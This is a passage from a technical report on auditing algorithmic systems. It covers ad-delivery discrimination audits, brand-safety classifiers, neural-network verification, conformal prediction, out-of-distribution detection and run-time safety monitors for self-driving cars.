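A platform could reply that lumber ads reach men because more men are qualified for the work, and US law allows employers to consider genuine job qualifications. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, tested this explanation by pairing jobs that need similar qualifications but employ different proportions of men and women. One pair was driving jobs at Domino's, where 98% of drivers were men, and at the grocery service Instacart, where more than half were women. The other pairs were software engineering jobs at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales jobs at a car dealership and a jeweller.

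They ran each pair three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn. All nine comparisons on Facebook showed a statistically significant gender difference. On LinkedIn, only one did, and barely. Nine independent tests at the 5% level have a 37% chance of producing at least one significant result even if the platform treats both ads the same, so the one LinkedIn result is little evidence of skew. The LinkedIn data don't rule out a small skew either, because some of the ads had only a few hundred views.

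In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) used the fact that 25% of students at American for-profit colleges are Black, compared with 14% at public ones. They chose three colleges of each kind, all with online courses and fairly open admissions, and ran paired ads on Meta with similar wording and no pictures of people. The for-profit college's ad reached a larger share of Black users in all six comparisons, and the difference was significant in five. The gap was 7 percentage points in one comparison of Strayer University with Colorado State University, and 11 points in a comparison that used realistic ads showing students' faces.

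In another test, Imana and colleagues advertised colleges that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. The audience for a DeVry University ad was 52% Black, compared with 44% for a Colorado State ad. If each ad had reached 1,500 people, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.8 percentage points, so an 8-point gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

These audits are strong evidence that Meta's delivery system treated the paired ads differently, but they don't show why. Two colleges have different names and websites, and people may know one better than the other. The system may also have learned from past clicks or from a college's earlier targeting. Outsiders can't tell whether its predictions were accurate, because they receive only totals for each ad and can't compare a group's predicted click rate with its real one. Under the US legal doctrine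 of disparate impact, however, unequal outcomes can be enough to require the platform to justify its system.

The audits also didn't examine the data that trained the delivery models, so they provide no evidence about synthetic data. Their results can become outdated because platforms keep changing their models. A gap measured in 2019 may be larger, smaller or absent today.

### Testing Meta's correction from outside

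Meta made one such change after a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice over housing ads. Its Variance Reduction System adjusts an ad's bids while it runs to bring the mix of people who see the ad closer to the mix in the target audience. The settlement defines the mismatch, or variance, as half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's target share and its actual share. If the target is half men and half women but men receive 40% of the views, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%. For housing ads with at least 1,000 views, Meta must keep gender variance within 10% for 91.7% of ads and racial variance within 10% for 81%.

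To test the system, Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of identical ads, labelling one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which turns on the correction. Because real housing ads must have the label, they advertised other things, such as golf and hair products. Racial variance was above 10% in all 18 unlabelled ads tested for race, and below 10% in all 18 labelled ones. Gender variance was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 unlabelled ads tested for gender.

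The test shows clearly that the label changes who sees an ad, but it is weaker evidence that Meta meets the settlement's target. That target depends on how many ads of every kind each group saw over the previous 30 days, which outsiders can't observe. The researchers estimated the target by averaging the results of the corrected ads. If the correction consistently favoured one group, the estimated target would move in the same direction, and the corrected ads would still appear accurate.

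The correction also had drawbacks. Labelled ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. In four of the six ad pairs for the hair product, both groups being compared saw the ad less often. Some of these differences may come from competition, because the researchers showed the two ads in each pair to separate random audiences so the ads wouldn't bid against each other.

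Meta has voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads. In the researchers' test, the audience for the hair-product ad was 60–65% Black with no label, 55–60% with a job or credit label, and 43–44% with the housing label. The voluntary version therefore had much less effect than the housing version in this test, which covered only one product.

The settlement's official reviewer, a consulting firm called Guidehouse, could not have found this. It recalculates the variance of housing ads from totals that Meta supplies. It runs no test ads, receives no information about costs and can do little to check whether the totals are right. Meta proposed the firm and pays for its work, although the Department of Justice had to agree.

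Even correct totals can hide unequal access, because the settlement counts views instead of people. An ad that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times has a gender variance of zero if the target is half men and half women. The settlement also counts ads equally regardless of size. It allows 19% of larger housing ads to exceed the 10% limit for race, and these could be the ones with the most views. Imana and colleagues illustrated this with a sample of nearly 33,000 political ads, in which the largest 19% received 79% of the views. They found no evidence that Meta exploits this, but the reviewer could check by comparing the sizes of the ads that meet the limit and those that don't.

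### Skew in a government campaign

An advertiser can also look for skew in its own campaigns. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, worked with a US state agency that used Google Search ads to promote help for people starting businesses. The agency wanted equal numbers of men and women to see the ads. In one campaign, set to maximise clicks, men received 55.0% of views over 31 weeks. In another, set to maximise further clicks on the agency's website, men received 48.6%.

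The researchers couldn't isolate the cause because they had no paired ad for comparison. Men clicked more often in the first campaign, so a system that maximises clicks could have favoured them.

The percentages also leave out people whose gender Google labels "unknown". If a third of the views came from these people, and men accounted for 40% of those views, the true share of men in the first campaign would be ⅔ × 55% + ⅓ × 40% = 50%. The apparent skew would then come entirely from the missing labels. An audit based on voter records avoids this problem, but an advertiser running an ordinary campaign usually has only the platform's labels.

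To reduce the skew, the agency divided its budget between campaigns aimed at men and campaigns aimed at women. Google doesn't let advertisers target people of unknown gender on their own, so some campaigns combined them with men or women. In the campaigns that excluded them, the men's share of views fell from 55.0% to 52.2%, but each view cost more. Including them was cheaper, but the men's share was 54.7%, with a 99% confidence interval of 53.3% to 56.1%. Corpus and Koenecke describe this as a reduction in skew, but such a small change could easily be chance. The men's share of spending fell more clearly in this version, from 56.3% to 53.2%.

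### Classifiers that rate the page

Advertisers on ordinary websites often pay a separate company to keep their ads off harmful pages. Two of the main vendors are DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science (IAS). Before the auction, the vendor's classifier rates the page, and the advertiser's buying software uses the rating to decide whether to bid. If the ad wins, code inside it can check the page again and either block the ad or report the problem. Advertisers can also supply a list of words to avoid.

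An auction takes a fraction of a second and leaves little time to read a new page, so vendors rate many pages in advance. If a page has no rating of its own, the software may use the rating for the whole website. That is reasonable for a site about gardening but risky for one where anybody can add a page.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 pages is harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of the harmful pages but also wrongly blocks 2% of the others. Out of a million pages, it blocks 950 harmful ones and 19,980 harmless ones, and it lets 50 harmful ones through. About 99.995% of the pages it accepts are harmless, so the vendor could accurately report an excellent safety rate. Yet a journalist could find 50 embarrassing examples, and over 95% of the blocked pages would belong to publishers who had wrongly lost advertising.

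The reported rate could be higher still if the vendor used the same classifier to choose the pages and to grade them. The classifier would then count the 50 harmful pages as safe both times, and the vendor would report 100%. Testing a model on data from the generator that produced its training data has the same weakness.

### Adalytics' studies

The 2024 study *"AI" brand safety technology*, by the advertising research firm Adalytics, began with a request from a multinational company. The company's media agency, buying platform and brand-safety vendor had all told it that its campaigns were "100% brand safe". It asked Adalytics to check, and Adalytics found the company's ads on pages with sexually explicit titles.

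Adalytics then asked marketers from several large companies which pages they would consider unsuitable. Most of the study's examples came from Fandom, a site where fans write wikis about games, films and television. Adalytics recorded the ads on these pages, partly from a public archive of web traffic, and examined their code. It found ads for major brands, including Microsoft, Disney and Procter & Gamble, on pages whose titles contained racial slurs, sexual terms or references to violence. The code of some ads, including one on a page that repeated a racial slur 5,861 times, appeared to refer to charges for DoubleVerify's or IAS's brand-safety services.

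On some pages, the researchers could also see the risk ratings that IAS's server returned. These ratings cover seven categories, whose meanings Adalytics inferred from abbreviations such as "vio" for violence:

| Page | Rating |
|---|---|
| Wiki page with a racial slur in decorative letters as its title | Very low risk in all seven categories |
| Wiki page with a title referring to child sexual abuse images | Very low risk in all seven categories |
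| Wiki page with another sexually explicit title | High risk for adult content |
| Article about pumpkin spice lattes | Medium risk for alcohol |
| Tripadvisor's Swiss home page | Medium risk for adult content |

The classifier evidently recognised some explicit pages, but it missed others whose titles should have been easy to flag. It also rated some apparently harmless pages as risky. In the archive, the *Washington Post*'s home page had a medium rating for violence in 10 of the 12 months from April 2023 to March 2024. The rating may accurately describe the day's news, but an advertiser that blocks medium-risk pages would withdraw its money from the newspaper.

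Adalytics acknowledges that it used a convenience sample and can't estimate how common these placements are. The researchers looked for pages likely to cause trouble, much as testers search for failures in a driving simulator, so the study shows only that failures occur. The vendors' code in an ad may have had another purpose, such as detecting bots. Some advertisers may have chosen permissive settings, and others may have received refunds that the researchers couldn't see.

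Who is responsible depends on the advertiser's settings. If an advertiser accepted every page on Fandom, its ad could appear beside a slur even though the classifier had rated the page correctly. Adalytics argues that configuration errors are unlikely to explain every placement, since it saw ads from hundreds of brands and several large agencies. The IAS ratings are better evidence of classification errors because they don't depend on the advertiser's settings.

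DoubleVerify disputed the study, arguing that Adalytics had sought out extreme examples and ignored the settings its customers had chosen. Both sides have commercial interests. Adalytics sells analysis to advertisers, so it benefits when they doubt the established vendors. The vendors earn money from both advertisers and the publishers whose pages they rate. DoubleVerify received $45.5 million from customers on the selling side in 2023, and IAS received $15.7 million from publishers in the first quarter of 2024.

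In February 2025, Adalytics reported that ads for major brands had appeared on an image-sharing site that had hosted child sexual abuse material. US senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Google, Amazon, DoubleVerify and IAS to ask how this had happened, and also wrote to two industry bodies that certify advertising services. Image-sharing sites are particularly hard for text-based classifiers to assess because a harmful picture may have no words around it.

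### Reports that advertisers do not receive

Several advertisers told Adalytics that their vendors' reports cover whole websites rather than individual pages. A company can learn that 10,000 of its ads appeared on Fandom, for example, but not whether any of them appeared on the page with 5,861 slurs. It therefore can't check the vendor's ratings or find out whether its own settings caused the problem.

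An advertiser with a list of the pages where its ads ran could have people review a random sample. By the rule of three, if all 300 placements in a sample were acceptable, the advertiser could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all placements were unsuitable. A campaign of 100 million ads could still include nearly a million unsuitable placements, and some companies told Adalytics they wanted none. The advertiser could also search the full list for words it had asked the vendor to block. A single match would be enough to start an investigation, although the search would miss harmful images.

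Google's Performance Max and Meta's Advantage+ automate more of the process. The advertiser supplies a goal, a budget, and text and pictures, and the platform decides much of the rest. A Performance Max campaign can place ads on Google Search, YouTube, Gmail and other websites. For years its placement report showed how often ads appeared in each place but not how many clicks or sales resulted. Google added a breakdown of results by channel only in 2025. Advantage+ can treat an advertiser's choice of audience as a suggestion and show the ad to other people.

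This automation also makes paired tests harder to run. If the platform can change the audience and combine text and pictures differently for each viewer, researchers can't easily vary one element and hold the rest constant. They could still compare two complete campaigns, but would have trouble tracing a difference to one picture.

### The Media Rating Council's rules

Advertisers who can't check a vendor themselves may rely on the Media Rating Council, an American industry body that accredits measurement services after an audit. It accredits both property-level checks, which classify a website, app or page from its text and keywords, and content-level checks, which also cover images, video and audio.

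Vendors often marketed the simpler check as "brand safety", although the 2012 guidelines behind it never mention safety. In October 2025, Ivie, Torrieri and colleagues announced in *Policy for Property-Level Ad Verification Representations* that the council would stop accrediting vendors that marketed it this way, after a six-month grace period. Vendors with only property-level accreditation must also disclose how often they revisit pages, when an unrated page takes its rating from the whole site, and that they ignore images, video and audio.

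These disclosures address several possible explanations for Adalytics' findings. For instance, an advertiser who knows that a vendor revisits a wiki once a month can decide to avoid wikis. But the policy doesn't require the classifiers to be more accurate, and vendors may still use the word "suitability" for the simpler check if they explain its limits. Few companies have applied for content-level accreditation since the council introduced it in 2018, and even fewer have received it.

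Accreditation is voluntary, so a company can leave. Meta has withdrawn from its brand-safety audit, leaving advertisers on its platforms without that outside check. The withdrawal makes it harder for outsiders to detect a decline in Meta's classifiers, though it isn't evidence that they got worse.

In July 2026, the Media Rating Council addressed AI more broadly in *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026). The guidance sets out nine principles, including explainability, which it defines as having outputs that "are explainable and allow for validation". It applies this principle through existing requirements for data quality, evidence that a model works, and disclosure. A vendor could meet all of these requirements and still be unable to explain why its classifier rated a particular page as safe.

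For auctions, the guidance interprets an existing standard as calling for a list of the features that contributed most to an ad's placement and price. This list could help an advertiser spot problems such as heavy reliance on location, but the advertiser would still need evidence that it accurately reflected how the system made its decisions.

The Media Rating Council plans to finish more complete AI standards in early 2027. Its list of risks to address includes "Blackbox placements", which it doesn't define, and the accuracy of simulated audiences. Until then, it suggests questions for buyers to ask, such as what a vendor treats as the "truth" when it develops a model and how often it retrains that model.

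### Simulated audiences

An advertiser might ask a thousand simulated customers, instead of real viewers, which of two ads they prefer, or a measurement company might use a simulated audience to estimate who watched a programme. This saves money and avoids collecting personal data, but the results are useful only if real people would have responded the same way.

Some of the evidence is encouraging. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model, which answered survey questions as that person. The model matched people's answers 85% as well as the same people matched their own answers two weeks later. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the results of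 70 survey experiments. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85.

Predictions for individuals can be much less accurate. For *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Peng, Toubia and colleagues (2025) built simulated versions of real people and compared the simulations' answers with the people's own in 19 new studies. The correlation averaged only about 0.2. This is consistent with the result for survey experiments, because a model can predict which message most people will prefer without predicting which individuals will prefer it.

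An advertiser can choose between two slogans by predicting the average response, but ad delivery requires predicting how each viewer will respond. All three studies also measured answers to questions, and people who say they like an ad may never click on it. A company that wants to use a simulated audience for ad delivery would need to compare the simulation's predictions with real clicks, separately for each group that matters.

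In the auction for the job ad, a fairly small error could exclude a whole group. Suppose a simulated audience leads the platform to predict that 1% of women will click when the true rate is 1.6%. The ad should be worth $0.16 in auctions for women, enough to beat the rival at $0.15, but the platform values it at $0.10 and never shows it to them. No woman clicks, so the platform gets no data that would correct the prediction. If it showed the ad to 10,000 randomly chosen women, it would get about 160 clicks instead of the predicted 100. Chance would usually change either number by only 10 or 20 clicks, so the error would be easy to see.

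## Proofs, statistical guarantees and monitoring during operation

Engineers can sometimes limit the harm a model can do without understanding how it works. They may be able to prove that its output stays the same across a range of inputs, or guarantee how often its set of answers will include the right one. They can also add a component that monitors the model in use and can override it. All of these methods depend on assumptions that synthetic data can violate.

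### Proving that an output won't change

Formal verification of a neural network means proving that the network has a stated property for every input in a given set. The most common property is local robustness. Engineers take an image x that the network classifies correctly, allow every pixel value to change by up to ε, and try to prove that the answer stays the same:

class(x′) = class(x) for every image x′ in which no pixel value differs from x by more than ε

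Even a tiny ε allows far too many images to test one by one. Verification tools therefore use bound propagation, which carries a range of possible values through the network instead of a single value. Take a toy detector whose only input is the brightness x of one pixel, from 0 to 1, and which has two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, 2x − 0.5)

h₂ = max(0, x − 0.5)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

An output above zero means "pedestrian". Suppose the pixel has a brightness of 0.5 and may change by 0.1 in either direction. Then x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, h₁ between 0.3 and 0.7, and h₂ between 0 and 0.1. The output can't fall below 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.1, so the detector reports a pedestrian for every allowed brightness.

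If the brightness may change by 0.2, the same calculation gives a lower limit of 0.1 − 2 × 0.2 = −0.3, and the proof fails even though the output never goes below zero. The limit is too low because the calculation combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, which no single brightness produces. One remedy is to split the range at 0.5 and treat each half separately, which gives a lower limit of 0.1 in both halves and completes the proof.

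Another remedy is to use sloping lines as bounds. Over this range h₂ never exceeds 0.5x − 0.15, so the output is at least (2x − 0.5) − 2 × (0.5x − 0.15) = x − 0.2, which is never less than 0.1. The best tools combine sloping bounds with splitting. Each split can double the number of pieces left to check, so a proof for a large network may take days or never finish.

### Results from the 2026 competition

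Researchers compare their tools in an annual competition. Eleven teams submitted tools in 2026, up from eight in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The latest results come from Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding an input that violates it. These are some of its results:

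| Task | Network parameters | Cases | Proven | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Photographs of objects (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Indoor objects seen by a moving camera | 0.5–7.4 million | 100 | 93 | 6 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Safety-related sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |

The VGG-16 result shows that tools can handle a fairly large network, but size isn't a good guide to difficulty. Some of the 18 VGG-16 cases allowed only one pixel to change. The traffic-sign networks were about a hundredth of the size, yet no tool proved any property for them. The most accurate of these networks recognised 96% of German test signs, so high test accuracy did not mean that tools could prove its answers stable.

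Training a network to make proofs easier tends to make it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give figures for some of the best networks of this kind on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs of ten kinds of object. One network, trained for changes in pixel values of up to 2/255 of their range, classified 84% of the images correctly, and the tool could also prove robustness for 66%. Another, trained for changes of up to 8/255, classified 57% correctly, with proofs for 35%.

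The tools also make mistakes. Eight of the thirteen gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, did so 94 times. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second and had no such errors, though the competition can't detect every false proof. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases in one set, while the overall winner proved 123. The α,β-CROWN team had proposed these cases and left out those for which it could easily find a counterexample, so a false proof might well have gone unnoticed.

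Rounding also complicates proofs, because many of them assume exact arithmetic, while computers round each calculation. In a set of 50 cases about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and Vibecheck reported 17 counterexamples, so they disagreed about at least one case. Neither lost points, probably because the rules accept a counterexample that only just misses the limit, without penalising a tool that reports a proof for the same case. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

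### Why "a pedestrian is recognised" isn't a provable property

To prove that a detector recognises pedestrians, engineers would need a mathematical description of which images contain a pedestrian. Nobody has such a description, and if engineers had one, they could use it as the detector. Proofs of local robustness avoid the problem by starting from an image that a person has already labelled.

The proof then covers only that image and close copies of it. If the pedestrian takes one step, many pixels along their outline change by far more than 8/255, and the new image falls outside the proof. In the moving-camera task, researchers defined the allowed changes by movement instead, but only over tiny ranges, such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

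The competition task closest to pedestrian detection used a simplified object detector and images 52 pixels wide. In 66 of 72 cases, α,β-CROWN proved that at least one of the detector's boxes would still identify the same object after small pixel changes. Even a complete set of such proofs would not cover pedestrians who don't appear in the chosen images.

Aircraft collision warnings are easier to specify because the network receives five numbers about the aircraft rather than an image, and engineers can write a requirement for whole ranges of those numbers. The 47 refutations are also useful because each one is a specific situation in which the network breaks a stated requirement.

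Some researchers use a generator to state more meaningful properties about images. In one competition task, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using a camera. The researchers attached an image generator to the front of the network, so the inputs became the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that vary the scene. They could then check properties for every position within a range, and several tools settled all 60 cases. But these results apply only to images that the generator can produce, so they give no assurance about how the controller behaves on a wet taxiway if the generator never produces one.

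The same problem arises with text. For the sentence task, researchers reworded sentences, partly with a language model, and converted each version into a list of 30 numbers. They checked whether a small classifier gave the same answer throughout the smallest box containing all the versions of a sentence. A brand-safety vendor could do this with abusive phrases. However, the box may leave out wordings that people use, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

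These proofs also cover only a single network, not a whole vehicle. *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS* (Sasaki et al., 2026) covers a separate competition for closed-loop systems, where the network's output affects its next input. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes complete verification as still infeasible for realistic systems with several learned parts.

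### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. It treats the model as a black box. Bashari, Lotan and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference*, describe the standard procedure, which works like this for a classifier:

1. Set aside labelled calibration cases that the model didn't train on.
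2. Give each case a score for how badly the model's output fits the right label, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gave that label.
3. Sort the scores. For m cases and a desired coverage of 1 − α, the threshold is the (1 − α)(m + 1)-th smallest score, rounding up if necessary.
4. For a new input, include every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 calibration cases and 90% coverage, 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.7. If a detector gives a new object a 60% probability of being a pedestrian, 35% of being a cyclist and 5% of being a road sign, the labels score one minus their probabilities, or 0.40, 0.65 and 0.95. The set contains the two labels that score no more than 0.7, "pedestrian" and "cyclist", and a cautiously designed car would plan for both.

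The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. If the new case comes from the same population as the calibration cases, its true label's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, which puts it at or below the threshold. If no two scores are equal, the coverage is at least 90% and at most 91%.

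The only real assumption of conformal prediction is that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The guarantee holds however opaque or inaccurate the model is, although a bad model will produce large, unhelpful prediction sets.

The 90% is an average over all cases, so the sets could omit the correct label for every member of a rare group, such as wheelchair users, and still meet the guarantee. Developers can calibrate each class separately, but they need enough cases of each. With fewer than 19 cases, only a set containing every possible label meets a 95% guarantee. For 99.9999% coverage, developers would need at least 999,999 cases, so conformal prediction doesn't solve the shortage of rare events.

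### Calibrating on synthetic cases

A developer with few real cases may want to calibrate on synthetic ones. The guarantee then holds for new synthetic cases, but coverage on real cases depends on how much the real and synthetic distributions differ. The total variation distance measures this as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event.

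Once the developer has fixed the threshold, "the right label's score is no higher than the threshold" is such an event. Its probability can therefore change by at most the total variation distance:

real coverage ≥ synthetic coverage − total variation distance

With 90% coverage on synthetic data and a total variation distance of 0.15 between synthetic and real data, real coverage could be as low as 75%. Suppose 15% of real scenes contain thick fog, which the simulator never produces, and the other 85% follow the simulator's distribution exactly. If the prediction sets never contain the right label in fog, real coverage is 0.85 × 90% = 76.5%. It would fall to 75% if the foggy scenes replaced only scenes that the sets would have covered.

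Developers usually can't calculate this distance. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls it impractical to estimate without the probability densities of both distributions, which nobody has for street scenes. The paper proposes other ways to estimate the lost coverage from unlabelled data. But as with the domain adaptation bound, developers can't tell from unlabelled data alone whether the right answers have changed.

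*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives generally tighter bounds. They use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which compares only the shares of scores below each possible threshold. To measure those shares on real cases, a developer needs correct labels, and with enough labelled real cases could calibrate on them directly.

Giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new one also helps. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows that the loss of coverage is at most a weighted sum of total variation distances, so very different cases can reduce coverage less if they have little weight. In *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026), which applies a similar method to controllers, the possible loss shrinks as the system operates closer to its calibration data. This result assumes that the model's errors change gradually from one situation to the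 next. A detector that suddenly fails to detect a pedestrian at a certain sun angle would violate this assumption.

Bashari and colleagues found a safer way to use synthetic cases alongside a small number of real ones. Their method takes a threshold from the synthetic scores but keeps it between two of the real scores. If the lower of these two is the 80th smallest of 99 real scores, for example, coverage can't fall below 80%, however bad the generator is. A good generator makes the prediction sets smaller than they would be with the real cases alone. In their experiments, which included photographs paired with generated images, the method worked with as few as 15 real cases. The real cases must still represent the conditions of use.

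A brand-safety vendor could use conformal prediction to guarantee that it flags at least 95% of harmful pages. With 99 labelled harmful pages, it would use the 95th smallest score as its threshold. But if a language model wrote those pages and they lack slang common among real users, the guarantee would apply only to pages like the generated ones.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A system can use out-of-distribution detection to try to recognise inputs unlike its training data and treat them with more caution, instead of relying on a guarantee to hold everywhere. A detector scores each input and flags it if the score passes a threshold.

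One common score uses the highest probability that the classifier gives any label. The detector might flag an input as unfamiliar if no label gets more than 40%, for example. Another score uses the classifier's features, the numbers that its second-to-last layer computes from an image. The detector measures how far these are from the average features of each known class, adjusting for how much the features normally vary (the Mahalanobis distance). It flags the input if even the nearest class is far away.

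*Towards Open World Detection* (2025) explains that researchers test detectors on "near" sets, which contain new classes similar to the known ones, and "far" sets, whose classes differ more. A common measure is the false-positive rate at 95%. Researchers set the threshold so that the detector correctly judges 95% of one kind of input, familiar or unfamiliar depending on the study, and measure how often it misjudges the other kind. Lower rates are better, and random guessing gives 95%.

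*Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares its own method, VNS, with eleven others on a classifier for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. These are some of the false-positive rates:

| Method | SSB-Hard (near) | NINCO (near) | iNaturalist (far) | Average of five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNS | 70.0% | 41.9% | 15.2% | 39.2% |
| RMDS++ | 84.1% | 51.1% | 12.1% | 43.5% |
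| Highest probability | 80.9% | 61.2% | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| ASH | 95.7% | 94.4% | 94.2% | 94.8% |

VNS had the best average, but its rate on the hardest set was still 70%. ASH did no better than guessing on this classifier. Performance can also change with the type of image, because researchers developed and tuned most detectors on ordinary photographs. According to *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026), some detectors struggle even with inputs that are very different from the training data.

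Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, explain why unfamiliar inputs can look familiar to a classifier. They trained a classifier on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped. A detector that used feature distance to identify the unfamiliar images scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

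To test whether a better distance measure would help, they trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Real detectors don't have this advantage because nobody knows in advance what the unfamiliar images will be. Even so, the classifier couldn't fully separate the harder unfamiliar sets from the familiar images, so the missing information wasn't in the features in a form it could use. Choosing the most useful features for one unfamiliar set improved detection on that set but worsened it on others.

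Probability scores have a different weakness, which is that they measure uncertainty about the label rather than how unfamiliar the input is. A distant figure may get an uncertain score because it could be a pedestrian or a cyclist, even though both are familiar classes. A mattress on the road may have the features that the model uses to recognise a van, and so be labelled a van with high confidence. Li and colleagues conclude that the approach is misconceived, and that larger models and training on examples of unusual inputs don't fix it. That seems right for near cases. For far cases, the better detectors can still catch some hazards, although a safety argument can't assume that they will catch them all.

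Synthetic data can cause a detector of unfamiliar inputs to raise false alarms or to miss inputs it should flag. If the model was trained on rendered streets, the detector may constantly flag real streets as unfamiliar. If developers instead use real images as the familiar examples and rendered animals as the unfamiliar ones, the detector may learn to recognise rendering and miss a real animal.

False alarms add up quickly in a car. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of familiar images and the camera takes ten a second. It would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. To reduce this to one false alarm per 1,000 hours of driving, the detector could wrongly flag only one image in 36 million. Requiring several flags in a row would help, but consecutive images are so similar that if the detector wrongly flagged one, it would often flag the next ones too.

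### Overriding the model

A run-time safeguard checks what the system is about to do and can stop it. The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which has three parts, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the system. A simpler safe controller can take over, and a monitor decides when it should. Engineers don't have to verify the neural network if they can show that the monitor switches in time and the safe controller then keeps the system safe.

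For driving, the monitor could enforce a minimum distance from the vehicle ahead. If that vehicle brakes as hard as it can, the car behind needs enough room to react and stop:

minimum distance = v × t + v²/(2b) − w²/(2c)

Here v is the car's speed, t its reaction time and b its braking rate, while w and c are the speed and braking rate of the vehicle ahead. Suppose both travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the car reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², and the vehicle ahead brakes at 8 m/s². The minimum distance is 15 + 75 − 56.25 = 33.75 metres. If the gap falls below that, the monitor slows the car, regardless of the neural network's output.

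The formula is easy to verify, but its inputs come from sensors and often from other neural networks. If the system overestimates the gap by 5 metres, it will accept a true gap of 30 metres as 35. If the vehicle ahead then brakes fully, the car will hit it at about 6.7 metres per second (24 km/h). If the system doesn't detect the vehicle at all, the monitor has no gap to check. The formula also relies on assumed braking rates. If worn tyres reduce the car's own rate to 5 m/s², the minimum distance rises to 48.75 metres.

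Synthetic data can affect a monitor through its safety margin. If engineers measure the distance error in a simulator with idealised lidar, like the one in the model-car study, they may find errors of half a metre and set the margin accordingly. The monitor would then fail if errors reached 5 metres on a real road, even though its code is correct.

A separate sensor for the monitor helps only if the two sensors fail for different reasons. If each misses one vehicle in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both miss one vehicle in a million. If half of each sensor's misses happen in heavy spray that blinds both, they both miss about one vehicle in 2,000.

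The monitor also has to check for the relevant danger. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes filters that check whether a planned manoeuvre would avoid collisions, stay within road boundaries and leave a fallback possible. It argues that such filters focus on immediate safety, and adds checks for the rest of the trip, such as whether the vehicle will avoid restricted areas. A robotaxi could keep a safe distance from every vehicle while driving into a closed freeway lane. To prevent that, the monitor would need information that the lane was closed, and in Phoenix, Waymo's cars had failed to recognise the closure signs.

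A fallback can itself be dangerous, as when Cruise's robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over after a collision. Staying still would have been safer in that case, but a car that stops in a fast freeway lane may cause a crash.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose cars driving a total of a million miles encounter 100 emergencies that the main software would mishandle, and the override prevents a crash in 99 of them. If the override also brakes without cause once every 1,000 miles, those 1,000 false alarms will make up about 91% of its interventions. If one false alarm in 500 leads to a rear-end collision, the override causes two crashes and prevents 99. At one false alarm every ten miles, it would cause 200 crashes and make the cars less safe.

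Engineers can reduce false alarms by making the monitor wait for more evidence, but this leaves the vehicle less distance in which to stop. In the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg, Uber's test car waited one second before braking, partly to reduce false alarms. In the example above, an extra second would increase the minimum distance from 33.75 to 63.75 metres.

The best field evidence for overrides comes from automatic emergency braking, which usually overrides a human driver instead of a neural network. IIHS reported that it cut pedestrian crashes by 27%, even though some systems don't slow for pedestrians wearing reflective strips. None of the 2025 and 2026 research on monitors cited here measures how often a monitor prevents a crash or brakes unnecessarily in a driverless car on public roads. A cruder safeguard failed in 2026, when Waymo's cars entered flooded streets even after the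 company had restricted their driving in bad weather.

The safe fallback is much simpler in ad placement because the buying software can decline to bid. An advertiser could let a short list of banned words override the classifier, and would lose very little from a missed opportunity. Publishers would bear most of the cost of false alarms.

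## Safety cases, standards and independent audit

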